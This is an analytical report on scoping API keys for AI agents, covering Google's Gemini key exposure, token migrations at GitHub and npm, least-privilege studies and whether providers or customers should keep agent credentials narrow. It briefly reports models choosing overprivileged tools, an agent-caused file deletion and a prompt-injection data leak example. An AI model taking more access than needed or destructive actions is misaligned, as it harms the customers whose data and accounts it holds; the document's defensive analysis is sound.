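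Leon works for Truffle Security, whose researchers searched an archive of about 700 terabytes of public webpages from November 2025. They found 2,863 working keys with this problem. The owners included banks, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The true number of keys was probably higher, because the archive covers only part of the web. These keys hadn't necessarily been misused.

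Truffle Security told Google about the problem on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that its keys were working as intended. It reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December, after the researchers sent examples from Google's own websites, and soon began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini. Google's first answer is understandable, because an unrestricted key was supposed to work for every service in its project. But a developer who published a Maps key in 2022 couldn't have known that one of those services would later hold private files.

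Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) includes self-reported figures from people who faced large bills. A small business owner in Canada reported a $10,000 charge, and a developer in Truffle's chat group claimed a million-dollar charge.

Google then withdrew the old keys in stages. It began requiring at least one restriction on any new key made in its cloud console. On 7 May 2026 it blocked unrestricted keys that nobody had used for a long time. On 19 June the Gemini API stopped accepting unrestricted keys. The replacements are the Gemini-only keys tied to service accounts, which Google calls "auth keys". Google planned to reject all the older "standard" keys, including restricted ones, in September.

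It isn't clear whether Google kept to that last date. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), a guide updated on 29 November, states that Gemini rejects unrestricted standard keys but doesn't mention a complete shutdown. It also gives a command for checking whether an old-format key can still call Gemini. Google may have postponed the final step, or the guide may be incomplete.

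### Why a scope must exclude later operations

A short formula shows why the Maps keys changed. Let *E*(*t*) be the set of operations enabled in a project at time *t*. An unrestricted key can perform

*A*(*t*) = *E*(*t*)

and a key with a fixed list of permitted operations, *L*, can perform

*A*(*t*) = *L* ∩ *E*(*t*)

that is, only the operations on the list that the project has enabled. Suppose a project had only Maps in 2022 and added Gemini in 2025. The unrestricted key gained Gemini on the day somebody enabled it. A key whose list contained only Maps would have stayed the same, whatever the project added.

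The list gives less protection if it names groups of operations, as the wildcards in Amazon's policies do, because *L* then grows whenever the provider adds an operation to a group. Google's auth keys have this limitation because they cover the whole Gemini API, presumably including any type of stored data that Google adds later.

A personal token can also gain access when its owner does. A GitHub classic token made by a new employee covers only the repositories that person can open. If the employee later joins a more sensitive project, the token covers that project too, even though it may be stored in a forgotten script's settings. A fine-grained token limited to selected repositories doesn't gain access this way.

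Fixed lists can also become outdated, because providers sometimes replace the endpoint that runs the model. Google's current examples for Gemini use an "interactions" endpoint, and OpenAI recommends its Responses endpoint over the older Chat Completions one. A key limited to the old endpoint would fail when the customer's software switched to the new one.

A provider could avoid most of these failures by defining its inference scope by what the operations do. It would promise to add a new endpoint to the scope only if the endpoint runs a model and gives no access to stored data or account settings. If a new endpoint saved conversations by default and let callers retrieve them, the provider could include running the model in the scope but leave out retrieving old conversations. Anything that didn't meet the definition would need a new scope that customers would have to opt into.

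### Platforms that kept broad tokens and platforms that ended them

| Platform | Narrow credential available from | What happened to the broad kind | How long both coexisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | October 2022 | Still issued in September 2026 | Nearly four years so far |
| Hugging Face | 2024 or earlier | Read and write tokens still issued in August 2026 | At least two years |
| Cloudflare | August 2019 | Still offered in 2025 | About six years |
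| Stripe | Before 2020 | Still issued in 2025 | More than five years |
| npm | Late 2022 | Revoked on 9 December 2025 | About three years |
| Google (Gemini) | 2026, for auth keys | Unrestricted keys rejected from 19 June 2026; other standard keys due to end in September | A few months, as planned |

The platforms have published few figures that would show which approach works better. GitHub's figure of "millions of users" doesn't show what proportion switched, because GitHub didn't say how many still used classic tokens. Comparing it with GitHub's total of well over 100 million accounts in 2025 doesn't give the proportion either, since many accounts never need a token. npm's result is clearer, because all its remaining classic tokens stopped working in one day.

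npm's result doesn't prove that attacks became less common. In its July 2026 announcement, GitHub described the powers it was removing from bypass tokens as one of the registry's largest openings for attacks using credentials. More than seven months after classic tokens ended, their replacements were still a serious risk. Ending a broad token helps only as much as its replacement is narrower.

Attacks and embarrassing discoveries seem to have driven these platforms to withdraw broad tokens. npm acted after Shai-Hulud, Google after Truffle Security's report, and Hugging Face removed its organisation tokens after a break-in. None of them ended a widely used broad token just because it had built a better one. But a crisis doesn't guarantee a complete migration, since Hugging Face kept its read and write tokens after the break-in.

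### How a migration works

Old, broad tokens seem to survive mainly because their narrow replacements lack some features, as at GitHub and Hugging Face. If a platform promises to withdraw broad tokens only once narrow ones can do everything, a few rarely used operations can delay the withdrawal for years. Narrow tokens may never support some operations, such as reaching several organisations with one token, because limiting a token to one organisation is part of what makes it narrow. npm instead set a date for the withdrawal and accepted that some customers would be worse off.

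An inference-only key is easier to introduce because it needs to support only the few endpoints that run a model. A provider could offer one before working out permissions for files, batches and hosted agents. It would need those permissions only if it also wanted to retire its broad keys.

A platform that decides to retire a token has to reach the people who use it, and some of them won't read an announcement. Google emailed owners of projects with unrestricted keys, but in *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong*, a recipient describes checking every key in every project the organisation owned and finding them all restricted. A warning is much more useful if it identifies the key and shows when a program last used it.

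Trial shutdowns can reach people who ignore email. The platform refuses the old credential for a few hours, restores it, and shuts it off permanently some weeks later, so the owner of a forgotten program sees it fail while there is still time to fix it. GitHub did this in the summer of 2021, before it stopped accepting account passwords for Git operations. Google worked in stages and blocked unused keys first, so it could remove some of the risk with little chance of breaking a working program.

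Forced expiry removes old tokens even if their owners do nothing. In September 2025, GitHub told npm users that their existing granular tokens would keep their expiry dates. In November it reversed this for tokens that could publish packages and limited them to ninety days, so any due to expire after 3 February 2026 would expire on that day instead. This guaranteed an end date, but many builds could fail at once. Spreading the expiry dates over several weeks would have made the failures easier for users and npm's support staff to handle.

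Changing a token's format can break existing software. Google's older keys begin with `AIza` and its newer auth keys with `AQ.`, and some programs reject Gemini keys that don't begin with `AIza`. In *Account restricted to AQ. prefix keys*, AGGREEM_GUPTA, who had deleted all the old keys as a precaution, assumed the new format was a penalty on the account and asked Google to lift it. Google's staff replied that its AI Studio website would now issue only the new kind. Another user suggested that older versions of OpenClaw and OpenCode, a coding agent, were checking keys against a fixed pattern. *Request to restore standard AIza key generation for my account* describes the same problem with another company's application.

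Some of the first programs to reject Google's safer keys may therefore have been agents. A model provider could avoid this by giving inference-only keys its existing prefix, but then nobody could tell a narrow key from a broad one by sight. Adding a marker after the prefix might solve both problems, since programs that check only the first few characters would still accept the key. Programs that also check a key's length or full pattern would still need an update.

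The order of changes matters too, because each one creates some work for customers. If Anthropic later lets customers choose which operations a static key allows, but only for newly created keys, those who are now replacing their workspace keys on its advice will have to replace them again. Anthropic could avoid this by letting an administrator narrow an existing key, as GitHub did for every bypass token at once.

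## Whether developers choose narrow keys when they can

Inference-only keys protect only the customers who choose them, unless the provider makes them the default. The share of OpenAI keys that are restricted would show how many customers do, but none of the large studies by academics and security companies reports that share for a model provider. Those studies have mainly measured permissions on GitHub and the big clouds, where most developers keep the broad access they start with, although more of them have been narrowing it.

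### Two much-cited figures

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) argue in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that least privilege is rare in practice. They cite findings that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had too much access and that cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. Neither figure measures what share of developers turned down a narrow option when offered one.

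The GitHub figure comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022). A workflow is a file that tells GitHub Actions which automated jobs to run, and GitHub gives each run a temporary token. The researchers collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories. They counted a workflow as over-privileged if its token could change the repository's code when reading it should have been enough. Every token could change code by default, so in effect they counted the workflows without a `permissions` field. Only about 900 workflows had the field, and 62% of those limited the token to reading.

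Developers had little time to add the field, because GitHub (2021) introduced it on 20 April 2021 and the data end in July of that year. The sample also leans towards workflows that need to write. The researchers found repositories through public events created by GitHub's automation account, so every repository in the sample had a workflow that had already done something there, such as pushing a change. The 99.8% is therefore weak evidence about what developers prefer, though it is good evidence that the default was broad.

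The cloud figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which draws on more than 500 risk assessments of customers' accounts at Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It counts a permission as excess if a person or program holds it but doesn't use it. The report ends by recommending a Microsoft product that finds and removes such permissions.

The 1% figure depends heavily on how many permissions exist. Microsoft counted more than 40,000 across the three clouds and found that over half of all identities were "super admins", with access to everything. An administrator who held all 40,000 and regularly used 400 would be using 1%. Some unused permissions still have a purpose, such as restoring a backup after a disaster.

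Other vendors report similar numbers. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* found that 209 million identities used 2% of 51,000 permissions. Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* cites the security company Permiso, which put the share of permissions used at 5.3%, and a CloudKnox survey in which at least 90% of identities used no more than 5% of theirs. These vendors all profit from alarm about permissions, but their figures would have to be far too low for most cloud permissions to be in use.

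### What leaked tokens can do

Anyone who finds a leaked token can check its permissions with the platform, so leaks provide rare evidence of the kinds of tokens developers create. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025), by GitGuardian, which sells leak detection, reports that 96% of leaked GitHub tokens had write access and 95% had full access to repositories. Of leaked keys for GitLab, another code host, 58% had full access and 41% had read-only access.

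In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the code that about ten million websites sent to browsers in September 2025. They found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services. The 119 GitHub tokens gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private, and administrative control of 7,942. Thirteen tokens gave administrative control of entire organisations. Access varied widely, from no repositories to 3,496 per token.

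One of the exposed tokens belonged to a developer of firmware for radio transmitters, which many makers of drones and toys use. The developer first told the researchers that the token could only read public repositories, then checked and found that it had full access. Evidently, some people create broad tokens by mistake, believing they have chosen narrow ones.

Demir and colleagues also found 181 working OpenAI keys, but they checked only the GitHub credentials to see what each could access. Checking the OpenAI keys might not have shown what ordinary customers do anyway, because developers who publish a secret key on a website are probably less careful than most.

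The gap between GitHub and GitLab suggests that how much access developers request depends on the options a platform offers as well as on their own care. Travis CI and CircleCI, two services that build and test code, both need to read their customers' repositories. Koishybayev and colleagues found that both asked for read-only access on GitLab and on Bitbucket, another code host. On GitHub they had to ask for full access to all of a user's repositories, because GitHub offered such services nothing narrower.

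Less is known about the credentials teams give to agents. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), again a vendor's report, counts more than 24,000 secrets exposed through MCP servers in their first full year of adoption. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to tools. The count suggests that many people set up an agent's tools with static keys, but it doesn't measure how broad those keys were.

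### How much the default matters

In February 2023, GitHub (2023) called its old default for workflow tokens "too permissive" and made read-only the default for new accounts and repositories, but left existing ones unchanged. Owners of older repositories therefore had to change the setting or their workflows if they wanted narrower tokens, so their workflows are a useful test of whether developers choose narrow permissions when these aren't the default.

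In *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Huang and Lin compared the late 2022 and September 2024 versions of 18,938 workflows. The workflows came from 5,246 active repositories created before 2023, each with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks).

| Date of the data | Workflows examined | Share that set permissions |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 447,238, from repositories of all sizes | 0.2% |
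| December 2022 | 18,938, from popular repositories | 15.3% |
| September 2024 | The same 18,938 | 25.1% |

The July 2021 sample is too different for a direct comparison, but the two later rows show a real increase in the share of workflows that set permissions. The new default didn't apply to these repositories, so the increase presumably came from people editing their files. It was slow, and at the same pace, these workflows would not all set permissions until about 2038. Only 9.5% set permissions separately for each job, as GitHub recommends.

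A workflow without the field may still lack write access, because an owner can also change the setting for a whole repository. But when GitHub announced a tool to help with the problem, it wrote that default settings still gave many workflows full write access they didn't need. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2025) examined 7,668 projects and similarly concluded that platform defaults and convention shape workflows more than recommended practice does.

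Anthropic and OpenAI both start customers with broad access. If their customers behave like GitHub's, only a minority would use a narrow option that they had to find and select in its first few years. A narrow default for new keys would reach everyone who creates one, except those who change it. How many would change it depends on how often it blocks something they need. GitHub's experience is less helpful here because its announcement came before anyone could know how many owners would switch back to write access.

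### Why developers choose broad keys

People notice when a key is too narrow but rarely when it is too broad, as Saltzer and Schroeder expected of access controls in general. GitGuardian describes developers under time pressure who grant every permission "just to get things done", plan to tighten access later, and often forget.

Restricted keys can also confuse even people who want them. In *API key permissions not working correctly* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the owner of an organisation describes creating a new key and giving it the permissions it seemed to need. A test script that asked the model to say a short phrase failed with the new key but worked with an older one that, according to the owner, had fewer permissions.

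According to the error message, the key lacked a scope called `model.request`. The message listed three things for the owner to check: their role in the organisation, their role in the project and the key's own scopes. The status code was 401, as if the key were invalid rather than missing a permission. The cause may have been a fault at OpenAI or a wrong setting. Either way, a developer with a deadline could get rid of the error by creating a key with all permissions.

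This owner found the problem on the first request, but an agent might run for weeks before it tries an operation that its key doesn't allow, perhaps at night and halfway through a job. Someone who has had that happen has a good reason to give the next key more permissions than seem necessary.

Careful developers also end up with broad permissions when the platform doesn't let them grant narrower ones. *Granite* (2025), a study of GitHub Actions, describes a job with three steps. The developer follows GitHub's advice and grants the job only two permissions, to read the code and to write to pull requests (proposed changes). One step uses a third-party add-on that attackers compromised in March 2025. The add-on only lists changed files, but it can also write to pull requests because GitHub applies both permissions to every step.

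Developers who create a key for a general-purpose agent may not know which permissions it will need. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that uses GitHub through an MCP server. With a classic token, the assistant has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and all of them work in every repository the user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two of these tools, both read-only. The user might next ask it to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and then to work in a different repository. A token limited to the permissions needed for the first task would block the second.

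One remedy is to start the agent with few permissions and ask the user whenever it needs another, but users tend to approve these requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But a user who sees a harmful request has probably just approved many harmless ones in a row.

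Leaving the choice to the agent doesn't solve the problem either. The same paper cites a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios, in which a less powerful tool would often have been enough. Six of the models picked an overprivileged tool in over 30% of cases.

### Why inference is an easier case

Most of these difficulties hardly affect a model key. The coding assistant needs different access at GitHub to summarise issues than to repair a build, but it sends the same kind of request to the model for both. The few permissions it needs from the model provider don't change over time. It usually needs two at OpenAI, and Anthropic's sample policy for Amazon's cloud lists five actions.

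A short list of permissions is also easier to get right. Suppose a developer has a 98% chance of setting each necessary permission correctly, and that the mistakes are independent. A key that needs three permissions works the first time in 94% of cases (0.98³), and one that needs fifteen works in 74% (0.98¹⁵). With a preset, the developer doesn't have to set permissions one by one. The owner on OpenAI's forum could have ticked a box marked "run models only" without ever seeing the name `model.request`. OpenAI's form could also send a short test request before it closes, so that the developer learns of a faulty key while the settings are still open.

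Developers usually know in advance when an agent needs more than inference, because they have to build it around the provider's file storage or sandbox. Unexpected needs for access are more likely to come from the agent's other tools.

Providers could also help customers narrow the keys they already have. GitHub's tool monitors a workflow as it runs and recommends the minimum permissions for it. A model provider receives every request made with a key, so it could tell a customer that a key has been used only to run models for three months and offer to restrict it. The restriction could block a job that runs once a year and needs broader permissions, so the customer would need an easy way to reverse the change.

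### Working out permissions from the task

Researchers have also looked for ways to set an agent's permissions automatically. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent hold very little by default and borrow more for a limited time, paying from a budget that slowly refills. For each minute, it pays

cost = *s* × (total weight of the borrowed permissions)

where a permission to read weighs 1, one to write 3 and one to administer 9. The multiplier is *s* = 1/(1 − *φ*), and *φ* measures how close the session is to a forbidden combination, such as having untrusted text, private data and a way to send information out all at once. An agent with one of those three pays 1.5 times the weight, and an agent with two pays three times. The system always refuses the third, whatever the budget. (Repeated requests also raise the price, by a factor left out of the formula here.)

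In their example, an agent has already read public comments, which count as untrusted, and then has to fix a build. Permission to read the code costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding write permission gives the agent a way to send information out, so the price rises to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes, writes for six and then gives up both permissions spends 93 units, including a small surcharge for the repeated request. An agent that takes both permissions at the start and keeps them for 20 minutes spends 240. These numbers come from a simulation with invented settings, and the authors acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether a model that sees such prices would economise.

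In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, independent researcher Noyan (2026) tested a different approach, in which a small model reads a task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. Noyan used 600 written tasks from an imaginary company with six departments. Each task was labeled with the permissions it required, out of fifteen, such as reading a database or emailing someone outside the company. Noyan trained the language model RoBERTa-large on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model that was given written instructions and six examples, and with a simple word-counting baseline.

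| Result on the 100 test tasks | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Word counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks denied a permission they needed | 21% | 11% | 43% |
| Tasks given a permission they didn't need | 23% | 42% | 33% |

Combining RoBERTa-large with a fixed limit for each department raised wrongful denials to 23%. At that rate, an agent with five tasks a day would get stuck or have to ask a person about once a day. Before the experiments, Noyan had required that, for real use, fewer than 10% of tasks lack a permission and average precision (the share of granted permissions that tasks really needed) be at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. The most permissive setting for Claude Haiku cut wrongful denials to 10%, but its precision fell to 0.70.

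The paper's headline result is more favourable. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by its risk, for a total of 31 across all fifteen, and measured how much of that total each method removed. The department limits alone removed 27.9%, and the limits combined with RoBERTa-large removed 84.4%. But removing permissions that a task needed also raises this score, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Comparing the method with an agent that holds all fifteen permissions also makes it look better, although adding RoBERTa-large still removed 78% of the risk that the department limits left.

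Noyan also tried fixed rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading an uploaded file and sending web requests. The rules changed nothing when added to the classifier and the department limits. When Noyan removed the classifier and applied the rules to every permission a department might need, they blocked 57 legitimate tasks, including 31% of the data department's. Only one of the 57 tasks used both permissions in a forbidden pair. In the other cases, the rules removed a permission the task needed because the department also held the other permission in the pair.

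The results are preliminary. With only 100 test tasks, Claude Haiku's 11% is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 19%. The tasks were synthetic and all legitimate, so the study doesn't show what happens when an attacker writes part of the task description to obtain more permissions. Training and testing also used the same six departments, so the classifier might do worse at a company that wasn't in its training data.

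Three of the fifteen permissions, all for reading data, accounted for 58% of the unnecessary grants at the setting Noyan recommends. The permission to read a database caused the most problems because it covered both harmless and confidential records. Noyan concludes that splitting such permissions into smaller ones would help more than a better classifier.

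## Whether the duty falls on the provider or the customer

Only the company that runs an API can split its permissions into smaller ones, but the customer usually knows better which of them an agent needs. Both therefore have a part in keeping an agent's credential narrow, and they could divide the work in several ways. A model provider might have any of these five duties:

1. to offer an inference-only credential;
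2. to make it the default for agents;
3. to warn a customer who creates a broader one;
4. to refuse admin credentials to agents;
5. to bear the losses when someone misuses a broad credential.

"Duty" here means what a responsible company ought to do, whether or not the law requires it. A provider could accept one of these duties and reject the other four, and an argument for one may give little support to another. For example, some agents need to manage accounts, which is a good reason not to ban agents from doing so, but no reason to withhold inference-only keys from agents that only run a model.

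### The case for the provider

The case for holding the provider responsible starts with the fact that only the provider can limit what a key to its API can do. A customer can use a gateway to restrict what its agents request, but the key inside the gateway keeps all its permissions. When a cloud company controls the permissions, as Amazon does for Claude Platform on AWS, the duty would fall on the cloud company for the same reason.

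The provider also knows best what a key can access, because it wrote the endpoints and knows about new ones before any customer does. It can still get this wrong, as Google did with its Maps keys, but the developers who relied on Google's advice were even less likely to notice the problem. However, the provider doesn't know how much the access matters, because a workspace full of test files looks much like one full of contracts.

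One change by the provider can protect every customer, whereas a gateway protects only the company that sets it up. Let *F* be the provider's cost of building and maintaining an inference-only key. Let *c* be a customer's cost of building its own restriction, and *s* the cost of selecting the provider's narrow key instead. If *n* customers want the restriction, it is cheaper overall for the provider to supply it when

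*F* < *n* × (*c* − *s*)

Suppose inference-only keys would cost the provider $300,000 to build and each customer $20 to select, while a gateway would cost each customer $2,000 in staff time. The provider's solution is cheaper once 152 customers want it. These figures are invented, but any large provider has far more than 152 customers. The comparison also leaves out customers who would never build a gateway and would stay exposed.

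The remaining premise is the moral claim that whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should do so. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea for accident law, where it is known as the "cheapest cost avoider" principle. If a factory can prevent an injury with a $10 guard rail, and its neighbors could prevent it only with a $100 fence, making the factory liable gives it a reason to buy the guard rail. Rosenzweig (2013), in *Cybersecurity and the Least Cost Avoider*, brought the idea into a debate about whether software developers take enough care to avoid flaws.

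Calabresi later restated the test as which party is better placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and then to act on that comparison. This version suits API keys better because a provider may be able to narrow a key at almost no cost but not know whether doing so would break the customer's agent.

Who is responsible under this principle also depends on the harm. Keeping a key out of a public webpage is easiest for the developer, while ensuring that the key can't remove members from the account is easier for the provider. The principle therefore makes the provider responsible only for the precautions that are easier for it to take, not for everything that happens with a key.

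### Secure by Design

*Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* is the main official statement of the case for placing the duty on the provider. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from more than ten other countries, and expanded it in October 2023. Its Secure by Design principles apply to makers of AI systems as well as other software. CISA wants these companies to judge themselves by whether their customers end up secure, not by how much effort they put into security.

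Several of CISA's recommendations fit API keys closely. CISA wants products to be secure from the first use at no extra charge, as new cars come with seatbelts. It also wants suppliers to recommend permissions for each role and show a warning when a customer departs from them. Its example is a medical office, where doctors can open every patient's record but a scheduler can see only what they need to book appointments. A model provider could treat an agent that only runs models as another role.

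Some companies do not meet the standard on price. Hugging Face lets administrators refuse broad tokens only if they pay for a Team or Enterprise plan, and OpenRouter reserved its short-lived inference tokens for Business and Enterprise customers. A person who runs one agent at home is unlikely to have any of these plans.

CISA also wants companies to replace "hardening guides" with "loosening guides". A hardening guide lists changes that make an insecure product safer, but many customers never find it or can't follow it. A loosening guide starts from a safe product and explains the risk of each change a customer might make. Anthropic's advice to use one workspace per integration works like a hardening guide, because a customer who misses it may create an unbound key. In a loosening guide, Anthropic would start from an inference-only key and explain what an agent could read or delete if the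 customer added access to files.

CISA also asks manufacturers to study how customers use security features and to publish anonymized results, which would help show whether narrow keys work in practice. OpenAI, for example, could publish the share of new keys that are Restricted, which outsiders currently cannot measure.

CISA notes that its guide is not automatically a regulatory document. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, which describes itself as "voluntary and not legally binding", asks signers to make a good-faith effort to progress on seven goals within a year. The pledge was still running in June 2026, when CISA listed 367 signers, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026). Its goals concern matters such as multi-factor authentication and patching, so a company could meet all of them and still issue only broad keys.

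Advice alone may not be enough. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (Biczók, Romanosky and Liu, 2025) argues that commercial software is less secure than it should be largely because consumers rather than developers bear most of the harm it causes. Some misuse of keys does hurt model providers, such as when thieves resell access to people who want to copy a model. But if an agent deletes a customer's stored files, the customer bears almost all the loss.

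### The case for the customer

The customer decides what an agent is for, which tools it has, where to keep its key, and which other passwords are on the same machine. The PocketOS deletion showed that those passwords can matter more than the model key. The provider sees only the requests that reach its API, so it can't easily tell whether an agent that reads strangers' email can also open the payroll database.

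Cloud companies divide security work in a similar way, which they call the shared responsibility model. According to AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon handles security "of" the cloud, such as its buildings and hardware, and the customer handles security "in" the cloud. The boundary depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual machine has to update its operating system, while Amazon does this for customers of its storage service, who still have to set permissions. Google Cloud likewise tells customers that they always remain responsible for their access policies and data.

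Shared responsibility depends on the provider supplying suitable tools. Amazon expects customers to use IAM to give each program appropriate permissions, and they couldn't do so if IAM offered only full access. A provider therefore can't cite shared responsibility to justify not offering an inference-only key.

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) explicitly states that companies that run model APIs should supply the access controls, and that their customers should use those controls to enforce their own policies. CoSAI is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Membership doesn't commit them to every sentence of the framework, but it would be awkward for them to reject this division of responsibility.

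CoSAI proposes that each activity have exactly one accountable party. It gives the example of a prompt injection that makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data from a database. The model provider is accountable for how easily such attacks fool the model, and the platform provider for keeping different customers' systems apart. The application developer should have limited what the chatbot could reach, and the organisation that deployed it should have decided which data it was allowed to use. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are both model provider and platform provider, since they train the model and run the API. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) starts from a more detailed scheme that divides 247 control objectives among five roles.

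Defaults don't fit neatly into these schemes, because a customer who leaves a setting alone still has an access policy that the provider chose. Google Cloud partly accepts this. It says that shared responsibility "stops short" of helping customers become more secure, because cloud products change constantly and most breaches result from misconfiguration. Its alternative, "shared fate", includes giving customers a secure configuration to start from.

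Providers' contracts put most of the responsibility on customers. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of late November 2026, a customer is "responsible for all activity under its account" and for the fees the account incurs. OpenAI's agreement with business customers has a similar clause. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, users of OpenAI's own agentic features are also responsible for "what access, authority, and instructions" they give those features and for setting appropriate limits.

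These clauses are good evidence of who pays now, but weak evidence of who should take which precautions, because the providers wrote them and a small customer has little chance of negotiating. A customer also can't set a limit on a key if the provider doesn't offer that limit.

### Offering a narrow credential

The arguments almost entirely support a duty on providers to offer inference-only credentials. Only the provider can create them, and customers who need more access don't have to use them. OpenAI fulfils the duty with its Restricted keys. Anthropic fulfils it for customers who can use federation, but not for someone who runs an agent on a home computer and has no identity provider.

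The main objection is that the cost would burden small providers. CISA acknowledges that smaller software companies may struggle with many of its recommendations. In the example above, a host with only 40 interested customers should build the key only if it costs less than $79,200. But a small host usually has fewer operations to separate, and if its API can only run models, its keys are already inference-only. DigitalOcean and Modular offer narrow keys despite being much smaller than Amazon. A young company might reasonably delay, but meanwhile it should avoid adding account management to its existing keys.

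An "inference-only" label might also make customers careless with their keys. Suppose a thief with a broad key can run up $17,280 in charges and do $40,000 of harm with stored files, while a thief with a narrow key can only run up the charges. The narrow key is the better choice unless the label makes the customer more than about 3.3 times as likely to lose it. But if the account has no stored files and the broad key can't manage the account, the two thefts cost the same, and any extra carelessness leaves the customer worse off.

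The provider can reduce this danger by describing the key accurately. A label such as "can run models and spend money" is less reassuring than "safe for agents", and the form could ask for a spending cap next to it. The label must also match the permissions. Amazon's `AnthropicInferenceAccess` policy can give customers false confidence because an agent that has it can download stored files.

### Making it the default

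Whether a narrow default is worthwhile depends on how often it prevents harm and how often it gets in the way. Let *q* be the share of new agent keys that need more than inference, and *d* the average cost of discovering the problem and widening the key. Among the other keys, let *u* be the share that would stay broad if the default were broad, and *h* the average harm that a narrow scope would prevent over a key's life. The narrow default is better when

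(1 − *q*) × *u* × *h* > *q* × *d*

Suppose 30% of agents need more than inference, and three quarters of the other keys would stay broad under a broad default, similar to the share of older GitHub workflows that still set no permissions in 2024. If a blocked request costs a developer $50 of time during setup, the narrow default is worthwhile when *h*, the expected loss from leaving one of those keys broad, is above about $29. If each preventable incident costs $10,000, at least 0.3% of those keys would need to have an incident. If the agent instead fails at night in the middle of a job and the failure costs $1,000, the threshold rises to 5.7%.

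Nobody has published the real rate of such incidents, and it may well be below 5.7%. The case for a narrow default therefore depends on blocked requests failing early, while the developer is still setting up the agent. A provider could help by asking on the form whether the agent will use stored files, batches or hosted sessions. It could also name the missing permission in the error message and let an administrator add it without replacing the key.

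A provider can't reliably tell from outside whether a new key is for an agent or an ordinary script, but it can set a default for agents by asking the person creating the key. If the answer is "an agent", the form can preselect inference-only, and the customer can still change it. Some people will give the wrong answer, but they will be no worse off than they are now, because both companies already start them with broad access.

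CISA warns that every new setting adds to the user's mental burden, which favors a single option for agents over a long list of endpoints. Anthropic could start with federation, where changing the default from `workspace:developer` to `workspace:inference` requires no new kind of credential. There is a good case for making inference-only the default for new keys that customers say are for agents. The case for all new keys is weaker, because many belong to programs that manage files or train models. Narrowing existing keys without asking customers would be even harder to justify, because it could break working programs.

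### Warning about broader credentials

Warnings are easy to add and don't block anyone, so most of the objections to a narrow default don't apply to them. A warning also gives the customer information it might otherwise lack, as Crane lacked it before the PocketOS deletion.

A warning from Anthropic would be most useful when an administrator creates a personal key without choosing a workspace. Anthropic can see both the administrator's role and the empty workspace field, so it could display, for example, "This key can remove members from your organisation." It could repeat the warning in the error message that lets the developer either add a header or use a narrower key.

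CISA wants alerts about unsafe settings to be repeated and hard to ignore, but it also recognizes that too many can cause alert fatigue, in which people stop reading them. Users of coding agents already approve most permission prompts, so another box to click may not change much. A provider should probably save its most prominent warning for keys that can manage the account, and describe access to stored files in ordinary text on the form.

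Programs also create keys, for example through OpenAI's administrative API, which can create project keys and admin keys. Nobody sees a warning on a form when a program creates a key, so the provider could email the account's owners or mark the key in its list of credentials instead. It could also send a notice later if a key that can manage the account has only been used to run models.

A clear warning shifts some responsibility to the customer. CISA thinks a customer's senior executives should decide how to balance security against other business needs, which they can do only if they know the risks. If a company reads that a key can remove its members and gives the key to an agent anyway, it has much less reason to blame the provider afterwards.

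### Keeping admin credentials away from agents

A complete ban on giving agents administrative credentials would go too far, because some agents have legitimate administrative work. A company might use one to close unused workspaces, disable old keys or lower the limits on projects that spend too much. Most of the harm from a mistake would fall on the company itself, which weakens the case for the provider overruling its decision.

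A ban would also be nearly impossible to enforce. A request to remove a member looks the same whether a person, a script or an agent sent it. Inference requests offer more evidence of an agent, because they usually describe its tools and include their results. But many ordinary applications also use tools, so a provider that refused admin requests from any key that had sent such inference requests would block some scripts by mistake. It would still miss an agent that ran the model with one key and made admin requests with another it found on the disk.

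Because Anthropic controls its own sandboxes, it can block some requests from agents running in them, but it couldn't apply the same check to an agent on a customer's laptop.

A provider can apply the rule to credentials, as OpenAI does with its separate Admin keys, so that it doesn't need to identify agents. A customer who wants an agent to administer the account can still supply a second credential, but has to do so deliberately. The customer can also keep that credential in a separate program that requires a person to approve each change.

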